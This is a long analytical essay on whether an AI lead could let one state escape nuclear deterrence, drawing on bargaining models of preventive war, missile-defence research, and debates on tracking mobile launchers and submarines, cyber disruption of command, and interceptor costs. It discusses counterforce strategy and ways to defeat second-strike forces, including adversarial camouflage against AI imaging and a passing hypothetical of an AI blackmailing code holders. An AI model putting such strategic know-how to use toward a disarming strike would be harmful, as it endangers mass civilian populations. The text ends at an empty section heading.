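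An AI lead would also differ from a gunfight because only one side might be able to disarm the other. A nuclear first strike on the United States would do little to protect China, since American submarines could still destroy China in return. China might instead try to make sure its own weapons were used, by launching them on warning of an attack or letting more people authorise a launch. Rendall and colleagues note that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground. They argue that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to launch. A false alarm could then start a war even if neither government had judged that attacking was worthwhile.

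### A leader with some protection

Like its rival, the country building a defence might become more willing to risk war. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence. Donald Rumsfeld, his Secretary of Defense, had argued that without one, hostile states could use nuclear blackmail to stop the United States from using force abroad. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, examined how such a defence would affect a crisis with a small nuclear power.

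Powell's model treats the crisis as brinkmanship. As in Fearon's auction, each side keeps raising its bid, here the risk of nuclear war, until one backs down or events get out of control. Powell defines a state's resolve as the highest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept to prevail. Resolve is greater when a state has more to gain by winning or more to lose by giving in, and lower when it expects more damage from a nuclear exchange. The model does not assume reckless leaders. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that American officials in the Cuban missile crisis were reluctant to raise the risk of nuclear war, but accepted some risk and knowingly used it to influence Soviet choices.

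A defence reduces the damage that the protected country expects, so it increases that country's resolve. Powell finds that a defence would give the United States somewhat more freedom of action and make a small nuclear state more likely to back down, but that both effects would be modest unless the defence were very good. He also finds that unless the defence were extremely effective, it would probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely, and would probably raise even the risk of a weapon hitting the country. These risks would rise because Americans, being better protected, would press harder in a crisis, even if they did not overestimate their defence.

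Protection against a nuclear attack can make an attack more likely. Suppose a country would accept a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on one of its cities to win a dispute. Without a defence, it will let the risk of an enemy launch rise to 2 per cent. With a defence that has an even chance of stopping the whole attack, it can let that risk rise to 4 per cent. Its cities are then no safer, and a nuclear launch is twice as likely. The defence may even put its cities in more danger if it leads the country to enter a dispute it would otherwise have stayed out of, since staying out carried no risk from that dispute.

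An AI lead might produce the same behaviour if it gave the United States a fairly good missile defence, or the ability to destroy many of its rival's weapons. Powell was writing about states with small arsenals, so his results don't show how large the effect would be against China or Russia. A shield that stopped half of an attack by a country with hundreds of warheads would still let so many through that it might hardly change American behaviour. The effect would grow as the shield improved, or as the United States became able to destroy more warheads before launch.

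### Why the danger may peak before the escape is complete

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent does not have to attack immediately. In the earlier example, war costs 1 and attacking now is worth 4. If the rival's chance of winning will stay at one-half for another year, it can take its half of the good this year and attack next year, which is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.1$. Waiting is slightly better, and it also gives the leader's programme time to fail on its own. A rational rival would therefore tend to wait until the last moment when an attack could still succeed.

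Katzke and Futerman add that the rival has to attack before the leader finishes developing superintelligence. If the rival could still deter the leader afterwards, the system would not have given the leader a decisive military advantage. The rival's best moment to act is therefore shortly before completion, when it has the clearest evidence of the threat and still has some power to stop it. If it cannot tell when that moment will come, it may act earlier to avoid missing it.

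The danger of a first strike in a crisis also seems greatest partway through an escape from mutually assured destruction, when the rival still has enough nuclear weapons to do terrible damage but is no longer confident that they would survive an attack. A country with secure forces can wait, and one with no usable nuclear weapons cannot start a nuclear war. Powell's finding about partial defences is consistent with this.

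Crossing this period quickly, as a supporter of racing might recommend, would reduce the time during which a half-protected leader could stumble into a crisis. It would also strengthen the rival's motive for a preventive attack, because the two sides would have less time to adjust their bargains. There may be no pace that reduces both dangers. The period also might not end. Fearon, in his later work on AI, considers a complete escape unlikely. If he is right, a leader that kept trying could leave its rival half-vulnerable for years, running all the risks of an attempted escape without ever gaining the safety it expected.

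### Would a rational rival bargain or give in?

One might object that a rational rival would never fight a stronger nuclear power. The rival could ask for compensation or accept American leadership, and either would be better than mass death.

The commitment problem makes bargaining difficult, but it can sometimes be solved. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. If a country leading in AI shared control of its most advanced systems, it would give its rival something lasting, unlike a promise or a single payment. It is uncertain whether any government would do this, especially after spending heavily to get ahead.

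The rival also has a commitment problem. Fearon points out that if it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting harsher terms, its bargaining position would not decline and it would have no need to attack this year. Secure nuclear weapons give a country something like this ability, but an escape from MAD would take it away from the rival just as it faced those harsher terms.

The model with a nuclear war predicts that one side will give in, and the objection is convincing for a deliberate nuclear attack. Powell's work on missile defence also supports it. If both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one backs down at the start and no crisis occurs. It is less clear which side would be less resolute. The leader would have better weapons, but the rival might be defending its independence or its government, and people usually run greater risks for those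 than for influence abroad. In Powell's model, crises occur when each side has reason to think that it is the more resolute.

The leader may also be unable to prove how far ahead it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan knew much more than Russia did about the quality of the Japanese army and about Russian weaknesses in the region. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Fearon explains that Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and that revealing Japan's plans would have made them less likely to work. An American government that could track Chinese submarines would face the same difficulty. Revealing how it found them could lead China to change how it operated them, but without that evidence China might not believe that it should back down.

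More information would not always make war less likely. Powell observes that Britain was unsure for much of the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As it grew more certain of his aims, it became more willing to fight. A rival that learned more about the leading country's plans might find them less threatening than it had feared, or it might find them unacceptable.

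Finally, a rival that gives in once may have to do so again. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon later modelled such disputes and found that a series of concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only a little. War can result when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, makes the other side much stronger. Powell adds that this shift in power has to be large compared with the damage that war would do. Letting a leader finish a superintelligence that could defeat nuclear deterrence might be a concession of this kind. The rival could not give up a little and wait to see how the leader behaved, because by then it might have nothing left to bargain with.

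## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear second strike

The arguments for expecting a war assume that an AI lead could threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has tried to show how it could. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six tasks that a country would have to complete at about the same time to disarm a nuclear power:

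- stop it from launching its missiles on warning
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- intercept the missiles that survive
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

He thinks these tasks have been out of reach because of their cost rather than physics, and that a country with a large AI lead could reduce that cost. He doesn't assume superintelligence. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he sets his scenario in the mid-2030s, when AI can do almost all routine office work and most programming. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival, and he thinks only the United States and China could attempt it.

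He considers a surprise peacetime attack the most feasible. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their missile submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. A government would be most tempted to strike during a crisis, but its rival would then send out its launchers and submarines, making the attack much harder.

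Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and at more length in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They expect the threatened country to respond to each advance, and they stress that an attacker would need to be nearly certain of preventing retaliation.

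### Destroying silos

Some strategists thought technology was weakening second-strike forces well before the current interest in AI. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that accurate weapons and better sensors were making it harder to protect nuclear forces by hardening or hiding them. According to their summary of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, improved accuracy raised the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent in 2017. An attacker in 1985 would have needed about 25 of those warheads to have a 90 per cent chance of destroying one silo.

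Suppose a rival has 200 missile silos. One modern warhead aimed at each would leave about 20 missiles, and two at each would leave about two. Three at each, or 600 in all, would have roughly an 82 per cent chance of destroying every silo, if the misses are independent. That ratio is much better for the attacker than the eight missiles to one that the Pentagon assumed in the early 1960s, and the improvement did not require advanced AI.

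Greater accuracy could also make leaders less reluctant to use nuclear weapons. An attacker that can hit a silo directly can use a much smaller warhead, which produces less fallout. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, a number that governments have accepted in other wars. That estimate applies only if the strike works, and a leader would also have to consider the deaths at home if it failed. Winter-Levy points out that even a successful attack would involve launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons.

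Even with perfect accuracy, an attacker would have to stop the defender from launching on warning, since missiles in silos can launch faster than any other nuclear forces.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are. Crews hide them in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and move them at night or under cloud. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to finding these launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures to train an AI system. The Pentagon has funded secret research on using AI to track launchers in North Korea and elsewhere, according to DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*. An attacker would probably bombard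 the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area would also save warheads.

Pimpale would add a large constellation of radar satellites, which can see at night and through clouds. But *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that countermeasures to such satellites were cheap or already available, and concluded that the satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much more vulnerable. Lalwani mentions decoy vehicles and netting over roads. In a crisis, a country could also shoot down some of the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage.

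Decoys can work even against an attacker that sees everything. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys that look the same from above. An attacker that fired 500 warheads at them would leave about half of the real launchers intact, even if every warhead destroyed its target. Better AI might identify the decoys by watching them for weeks, since real launchers need crews, guards and maintenance. The country would then have to fake those as well.

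Camouflage might fool AI that analyses images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites research from 2020 on camouflage made of "adversarial patches", patterns designed to make image-recognition software misidentify objects. Such a pattern might hide a truck from a computer while leaving it obvious to a person. An attacker could have people check the images, but would then lose some of the speed that made AI useful.

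Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a broader argument in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023). He doubts that any computer could reliably combine reports from many imperfect sensors into one accurate picture, a task known as sensor fusion. Fearon largely agrees, and attributes the difficulty partly to missing information and partly to having too many possibilities to check.

If two satellites each detect 20 vehicles at slightly different times, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match their detections. Computers can find the best match for two sensors without trying every possibility, but for three or more, no known method is both fast and guaranteed to find the best match in every case. Approximate methods often work well, though, so Geist's argument doesn't rule out AI finding most launchers. It is much stronger against a plan that requires finding all of them, because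 one wrong match could leave a missile intact. Winter-Levy isn't sure that the problem is strictly unsolvable, but he agrees that it is very hard.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks AI could become a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than it improves surveillance. A country could use AI to decide where to put decoys, or to generate false radio traffic that matches the decoys' movements.

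Random movement would help too. Fearon points out that if a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice. A launcher crew could choose its next hiding place the same way. This protects the crew only from prediction, so it would help little against satellites that never lost sight of the launcher.

### One hundred launchers

Suppose an attacker has found 100 mobile launchers and has the same chance $p$ of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is $p^{100}$.

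| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Against 100 launchers, a 95 per cent success rate would almost certainly leave some able to fire, even though it would be excellent in most military operations. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need to miss no more than about one launcher in 10,000.

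The outcomes for different launchers would probably not be independent, because a new kind of netting or a flaw in the tracking software could save many at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has found a way to fool the software, in which case half of its launchers survive. Otherwise, the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would then destroy all 100 launchers about 86 per cent of the time.

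On average, the attack destroys 97.4 per cent of the launchers. If failures were independent, the same average would give the attacker only a 7 per cent chance of destroying them all. Correlation makes complete success more likely for a given average because it concentrates the failures in a few attacks. But it also gives the attacker a 5 per cent chance of facing about 50 surviving launchers, whereas independent failures would usually leave a handful.

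Correlated failures also limit what better weapons can achieve. The attacker could fire a second missile at each target to make up for ordinary misses, but that wouldn't destroy a launcher it had never seen. Even with perfect missiles, the attacker's chance of complete success would be 95 per cent at most until it could rule out that the rival had fooled its software.

A country planning a disarming strike would have trouble ruling out a hidden countermeasure. As Fearon argued, nobody can rehearse such a strike under real conditions. An exercise against the country's own trucks would test its missiles and software, but it wouldn't reveal a countermeasure the rival was saving for war. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to have located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. That certainty would also require that no Chinese countermeasure had fooled the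 system.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound, and the oceans are noisy. Modern submarines are quiet enough that they have sometimes collided underwater. Winter-Levy says each submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one might achieve very little.

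AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites, and instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull. Pimpale relies heavily on satellites. Under some conditions, radar can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. He accepts that either method would reveal a submarine only for a time, and that underwater drones would then have to follow it. He expects AI research to make those drones much more capable.

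Winter-Levy doubts that there could be enough underwater drones to find a rival's missile submarines. Most have limited endurance and cannot communicate secretly over long distances, and it would take an enormous number to cover even part of an ocean. Some would have to work in waters that the rival patrols, where its navy could destroy them. The rival could also jam them, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

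According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. Winter-Levy attributes much of this success to noisy Soviet submarines and to geography, which forced them through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He doesn't think this ever made a disarming strike possible, because the Soviet Union had many other weapons and the advantage was temporary. But the advantage lasted for years, and a country that relied on a few submarines would have been in serious danger.

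American submarines can avoid detection more easily than Chinese or Russian ones because they sail directly into the Atlantic and Pacific. In an exchange published as *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical grounds for thinking American submarines were becoming vulnerable. Their objection gives little reason to think Chinese or Russian submarines are safe. The same technology could therefore threaten one country's second strike while leaving another's safe.

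A country with vulnerable submarines could keep them near its own coast, where its navy and underwater sensors could protect them. Fearon relays a more unusual idea that, if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow them. The submarines would still be exposed to satellites and missiles, and they would be confined to a much smaller area than an ocean.

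### Disrupting warning and command

An attacker could gain time by shortening the warning or by interfering with the response. Pimpale estimates that a missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine near the coast could travel 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, and he thinks leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation. He thinks AI is unlikely to be able to take over a warning system outright, but that it could find software flaws that would let an attacker delay a warning or make leaders doubt it. He cites the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding such flaws.

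Winter-Levy also thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. The American network for monitoring, ordering and communicating a nuclear strike consists of more than 150 separate systems. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and would survive a direct nuclear hit, so an attacker would gain little from locating them. To disrupt a rival's command networks, an attacker would probably have to break in beforehand and remain hidden. If the rival found the intruder, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker also couldn't test its software on the real networks, and any copy it built would be only as accurate as its intelligence about some of the rival's best-kept secrets.

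Fearon thinks the defender could protect itself fairly simply by disconnecting more of its nuclear systems from outside networks and verifying orders with random codes printed on paper, which no hacker can read. He concedes he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who hold the codes. But he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if such an AI existed.

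Cutting off a rival's leaders might not stop retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that Britain has been destroyed. The letter may instruct him to retaliate.

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a more modest goal for attacking command systems, which is to delay the order to retaliate by a few hours. The attacker could then use that time to hunt for weapons it had missed, instead of having to destroy everything at once. The delay would help a great deal against missile trucks that satellites could find, but it would do little about a submarine whose commander already had his instructions.

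### Intercepting the missiles that survive

Pimpale's plan depends on missile defence, because he expects even a good first strike to miss some weapons. American defences are far from adequate today. His longer study counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping any given one, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. Its chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 per cent, assuming that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently and that the attacker uses no decoys.

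The main obstacle is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the rival can overwhelm the defence for a tenth of what the defence costs. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender could add interceptors more cheaply than the rival could add missiles.

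This example requires a larger saving than he forecasts in the same article. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million. The two sides would then spend equal amounts. A $100,000 interceptor would require a cut by a factor of 100.

Even cutting costs by a factor of ten looks difficult on his own evidence. He examined the accounts of two satellite launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on producing what they sold, including technicians' wages and materials. If AI made research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, production would also have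 to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper.

Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of these savings. Production costs include engineers' salaries and components whose price mostly reflects earlier research. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost a few thousand. Military suppliers also spend more than commercial ones on paperwork and on workers with security clearances. But these prices are high partly because suppliers make few units. A country building 100,000 interceptors would already be spreading its research costs across all of them, so AI could save less on each one.

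The price of one interceptor is also only part of the calculation. If an interceptor costs $c_I$, a missile costs $c_M$, and the defence needs $n$ interceptors for each missile, the cost-exchange ratio is

$$\frac{n\,c_I}{c_M}.$$

If the defence uses one of Pimpale's cheap interceptors per missile, the ratio is 0.1. If each missile also releases nine cheap decoys that the defence can't tell from the warhead, $n$ rises to 10 and the defence loses its advantage. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data about them, and a rival could deliberately make its missile tests misleading.

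Interceptors in orbit could avoid this problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything, which would also destroy all of its warheads at once. But interceptors constantly circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to any launch site at a given moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many more for a missile that accelerates faster.

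Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, they could stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. Each additional missile in that launch would require another 1,600 interceptors, which would cost $160 million even at $100,000 each. The rival could therefore still add missiles for less than the defender would spend to stop them, unless each missile cost more than $160 million. The shield might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike if that strike had destroyed nearly all of them, but it could not replace the strike.

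A country would still have other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Besides the smuggled bombs and torpedoes that Fearon mentions, it could hide weapons in remote orbits or use hypersonic missiles that change course at random. He thinks the calculations needed to track large numbers of such missiles would quickly become impossible, especially if the country added decoys.

### Whether the rival could adapt in time

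Winter-Levy and Lalwani think much depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into military capability faster than the rival can respond. Pimpale admits that maintaining the ability to retaliate has tended to be much easier than maintaining a defence, and that a rival could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. But he expects a leader with better AI to counter these measures faster than the rival could invent new ones.

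AI speeds up some parts of this contest much more than others. Suppose 70 per cent of the time needed to develop a weapon goes on thinking and design, and 30 per cent on building and testing. If AI makes the thinking and design ten times faster, the project takes 37 per cent as long as before. Even if they take no time, the project still takes 30 per cent as long. Pimpale also expects experiments to become the bottleneck at some point. The rival's countermeasures face the same limit, but many are much simpler. For example, putting nets over a road takes less engineering than putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit.

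A rival could also see the biggest projects coming. It could hardly miss thousands of new satellites or an ocean full of drones, and even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for building its Golden Dome missile defence was three years. Software improvements could be harder to detect. If the United States suddenly became much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects, China might not know. Winter-Levy thinks a country's forces could therefore be vulnerable for periods without its knowledge.

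Many countermeasures don't require advanced AI. A rival can drive its launchers more often, build decoys, send more submarines to sea, or disconnect its computers. Other measures might need AI nearly as good as the leader's. A country with older AI might be unable to find the software flaws that a newer system could exploit, and it couldn't check whether its decoys would fool the leader's latest software. But the leader couldn't be sure that it had identified every decoy, and it needs more certainty than the rival does.

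The size of the lead also matters. Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and he thinks a leader would need two to five years. He thinks the lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to strengthen its forces. Russia has more nuclear weapons than China but almost no ability to develop advanced AI, and Pimpale expects it to rely on freely available models several years behind the best. The essay predicts that Russia will slowly decline, and that its nuclear weapons will give it time it cannot use.

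Countries with small arsenals would be in more danger than those with large ones, because an attacker facing a few dozen weapons has fewer targets to find and fewer missiles to intercept. Lieber and Press expected the strongest countries to be able to keep their forces secure and weaker ones to struggle.

Very rapid AI progress could undermine these comparisons. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within weeks or months, a rival might have no time to build anything. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say this could change their conclusion, and they want governments to take the possibility seriously even if it seems unlikely. They still expect some delay, because the leading country's armed forces would have to test the technology, write new plans and persuade political leaders to trust it. Fearon adds that building even a brilliantly designed weapon takes factories, production lines and thousands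 of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

He also objects that people often argue about superintelligence as if they were playing Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. If one side of the debate can answer every countermeasure by imagining a still more powerful AI, no deterrent can be secure. Anyone whose argument relies on such an AI should say what it would do about, for example, a submarine under the Arctic ice, and how its owner would know it had worked. His objection doesn't show that such an AI is impossible.

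### A weaker second strike

AI therefore looks unlikely to let a country escape MAD completely against China, or against Russia for as long as Russia can afford to keep adapting. It could much more plausibly help an attacker destroy more of a rival's weapons than was possible before, but strategists disagree about how much that would matter.

According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think an attacker gains little from destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal instead of 50, unless it can be highly confident of destroying all of it. The remaining 10 per cent of China's or Russia's weapons could still devastate the United States. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who go further and hold that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

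The other school, known as damage limitation, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and it has long influenced American policy. Its supporters think a country that can reduce its losses can make more credible threats, even if it never expects to escape unharmed. They might value an AI system that reduced retaliation from 300 warheads to five, though five could still kill millions of people. Technology cannot settle this dispute, because how much damage a government will accept depends on its leaders and on what is at stake.

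Fearon thinks a modest improvement in first-strike capability would be unlikely to lead to a planned attack. He worries more about each side's fear of a surprise attack in a crisis.

Lieber and Press think the United States will keep improving its sensors and precision weapons for conventional wars, whether or not it wants to threaten anyone's nuclear forces, so holding back would do little to reassure rivals. They also warn against further cuts in nuclear arsenals, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to find.

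The rival's precautions could be dangerous. Winter-Levy notes that driving a mobile launcher faster makes an accident more likely. A submarine that communicates less often is harder to find but also harder to call back. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that a government worried about its command system may remove steps from its launch procedure, which would make false alarms more dangerous.

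## How a rival would judge the size and meaning of a lead

China cannot run an American AI system to find out whether it could locate Chinese submarines. Its leaders have to guess, and that guess will determine whether they attack, disperse their missiles or do nothing. In Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes what the technology can do from what leaders believe it can do. He thinks their beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is actually approaching. A rival that guesses wrong could therefore attack the leading country over a capability that does not exist, or fail to respond to a real one.

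In Mueller's view, fear alone would not start a war. The rival's leaders would also have to decide that force was a good answer to their problem, which would depend on whether they believed an attack would work and how they expected the leading country to respond.

### A capability that nearly works

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops, each with 15 to 19 participants, on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that two groups reached different conclusions about whether AI could track and target the forces a country keeps for retaliation. One group, made up mostly of nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. The other, which included a prominent specialist in AI-generated fakes, disagreed because most machine-learning systems can be fooled. A rival government's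 advisers might well split the same way.

Some participants, whom Geist and Lohn call Alarmists, argued that it hardly matters who is right, because a tracking system only has to look effective for the other side to consider attacking first or building more weapons. Geist and Lohn add that a system that obviously failed would frighten nobody, but a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that works because it would leave both sides unsure.

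One example is a missile truck that drives away while the attacking warhead is in flight. If the flight takes ten minutes, the attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads to cover one truck. With accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby, it would need only one or two, but the opportunity would last only minutes. A rival that could not inspect American software could still see American missiles moving closer to its borders, and might judge the danger from that.

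The workshops took place before today's language models existed, and Geist and Lohn suspect that sceptics were underrepresented. But the fear they describe extended beyond the workshops. Russia and China both appeared to believe that the United States was trying to use AI against their nuclear forces. The United States wanted to track the launchers of smaller nuclear powers, and Russia and China worried that the same technology would eventually work on theirs.

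### Overconfidence and distrust

Beliefs about a new technology also change with experience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes three stages. At first, people expect too much and may trust a machine over their own better judgement. After some failures, they trust the technology too little, even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations match what it can do. Union generals in the American Civil War were in the second stage when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders that were already mature.

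Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous. Armed forces that overrate their AI surveillance may take more chances in a crisis. He admits there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces, so his stages are a way of thinking about the problem rather than a tested prediction.

The stages also describe people who use a technology and learn from its mistakes. A rival sees only demonstrations, leaks and boasts, so it may take much longer to correct its view. The two countries could be in different stages at the same time. For example, American commanders might distrust a tracking system that Chinese planners thought was almost infallible. China would then prepare for an attack that the Americans would never trust their software to carry out.

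A rival's existing forces partly determine how alarming a lead looks. Horowitz expects countries that are confident in their second strike to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems. He thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate. Some rivals might therefore react dangerously to an American announcement that others would barely react to.

### Suspicion without proof

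The model of preventive war in the earlier section assumed that the rival knows how much weaker it will become. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, drop that assumption. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that a government chooses to start. If the rival can see every such decision, there is no war, because a government that expects to be attacked for starting a programme does not start one. If a programme can stay hidden, the government may be tempted to complete it before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

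A simplified example shows how such attacks can go wrong. Suppose an attack to stop a secret project would do the rival 10 units of harm, and letting the project succeed would do 50. If the attack is sure to work, it is worth making whenever the chance that a project exists is above 20 per cent. Suppose also that the leader has started a project in two out of six equally likely cases, and that the rival's spies would discover one of the two. The spies find nothing in the other five cases, and there is a project in one of them. When the spies find nothing, the rival would therefore put the chance of a project at exactly 20 per cent.

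If the rival were slightly more suspicious, it would attack, and nearly four out of five such attacks would hit a country that had no project. If the loss from attacking were only 5, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent would be enough for the rival to attack, and almost nine out of ten attacks at that level would be mistakes. Reducing the loss from sabotage therefore makes it easier to attack the wrong country. The rival could promise never to act without proof, but that would give the leader more reason to start a secret project.

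AI makes it especially hard for a country to prove that it is not seeking a threatening capability. A country can forgo nuclear weapons, and inspectors can look for its enrichment plants. But the United States could not show that it had no interest in tracking submarines without also giving up AI research that it wants for other reasons. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, warns that AI might make important discoveries inside a small data centre while outsiders saw almost nothing.

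Debs and Monteiro's finding that visibility keeps the peace is also less reassuring for AI. In their model, it does so because the rival can credibly threaten to stop a programme it sees. A leader with nuclear weapons and data centres that are hard to destroy might carry on even when its rival can see the programme.

### Would a faster, more visible race be safer?

Kreps expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and she fears that long, uncertain wait more than a fast race that rivals can observe. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's "security dilemma", in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If they can't tell whether a new capability is defensive, they assume the worst. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises in Korea, Berlin and Cuba. AI progress,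 most of which comes from private companies, is harder to measure than a missile arsenal.

She also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals would be less likely to misread each other if their simulations gave similar results.

Whether clearer information would prevent war depends on what the rival would do without it. Suppose China sees a 30 per cent chance that an American lead will end its deterrent. With the numbers in the example above, it attacks if the chance is over 20 per cent, so it would attack even though the threat is probably not real. If it could learn the truth, it would attack only in the three cases out of ten in which the threat was real. But suppose the risk of nuclear retaliation raises the harm China expects from attacking to 25. It would then attack only if it were more than 50 per cent sure of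 the threat, so without better information it would wait. Learning the truth would lead it to attack in three cases out of ten instead of none.

Clearer information therefore calms a rival that would act on suspicion, but it can provoke one that would otherwise have waited. China would probably be more inclined to wait when considering whether to bomb American data centres, and more inclined to act on suspicion when considering a cheap cyberattack that it could deny. More general models also suggest that uncertainty can help prevent war. *Known Unknowns* shows uncertainty causing war, but *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that standard models predict too much war because they assume that states know what power shifts are coming. Some of those wars disappear from the models when states have to estimate the shifts from past and present capabilities.

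Kreps's case for speed is weaker than her case for visibility. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond, and abrupt progress would take that time away. The RAND workshop participants thought the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, before people understood its limits. Faster progress might shorten each of these periods, but it would also bring the next one sooner.

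Kreps assumes that rivals can observe benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She acknowledges that China might prefer secrecy, and that a country could lose out if it were open while its rivals were not. A close race would give both sides more reason to hide what they had. In her Cold War example, better information may be only part of the reason the crises subsided, since the superpowers were also building more secure nuclear forces at the time.

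### How far behind China is

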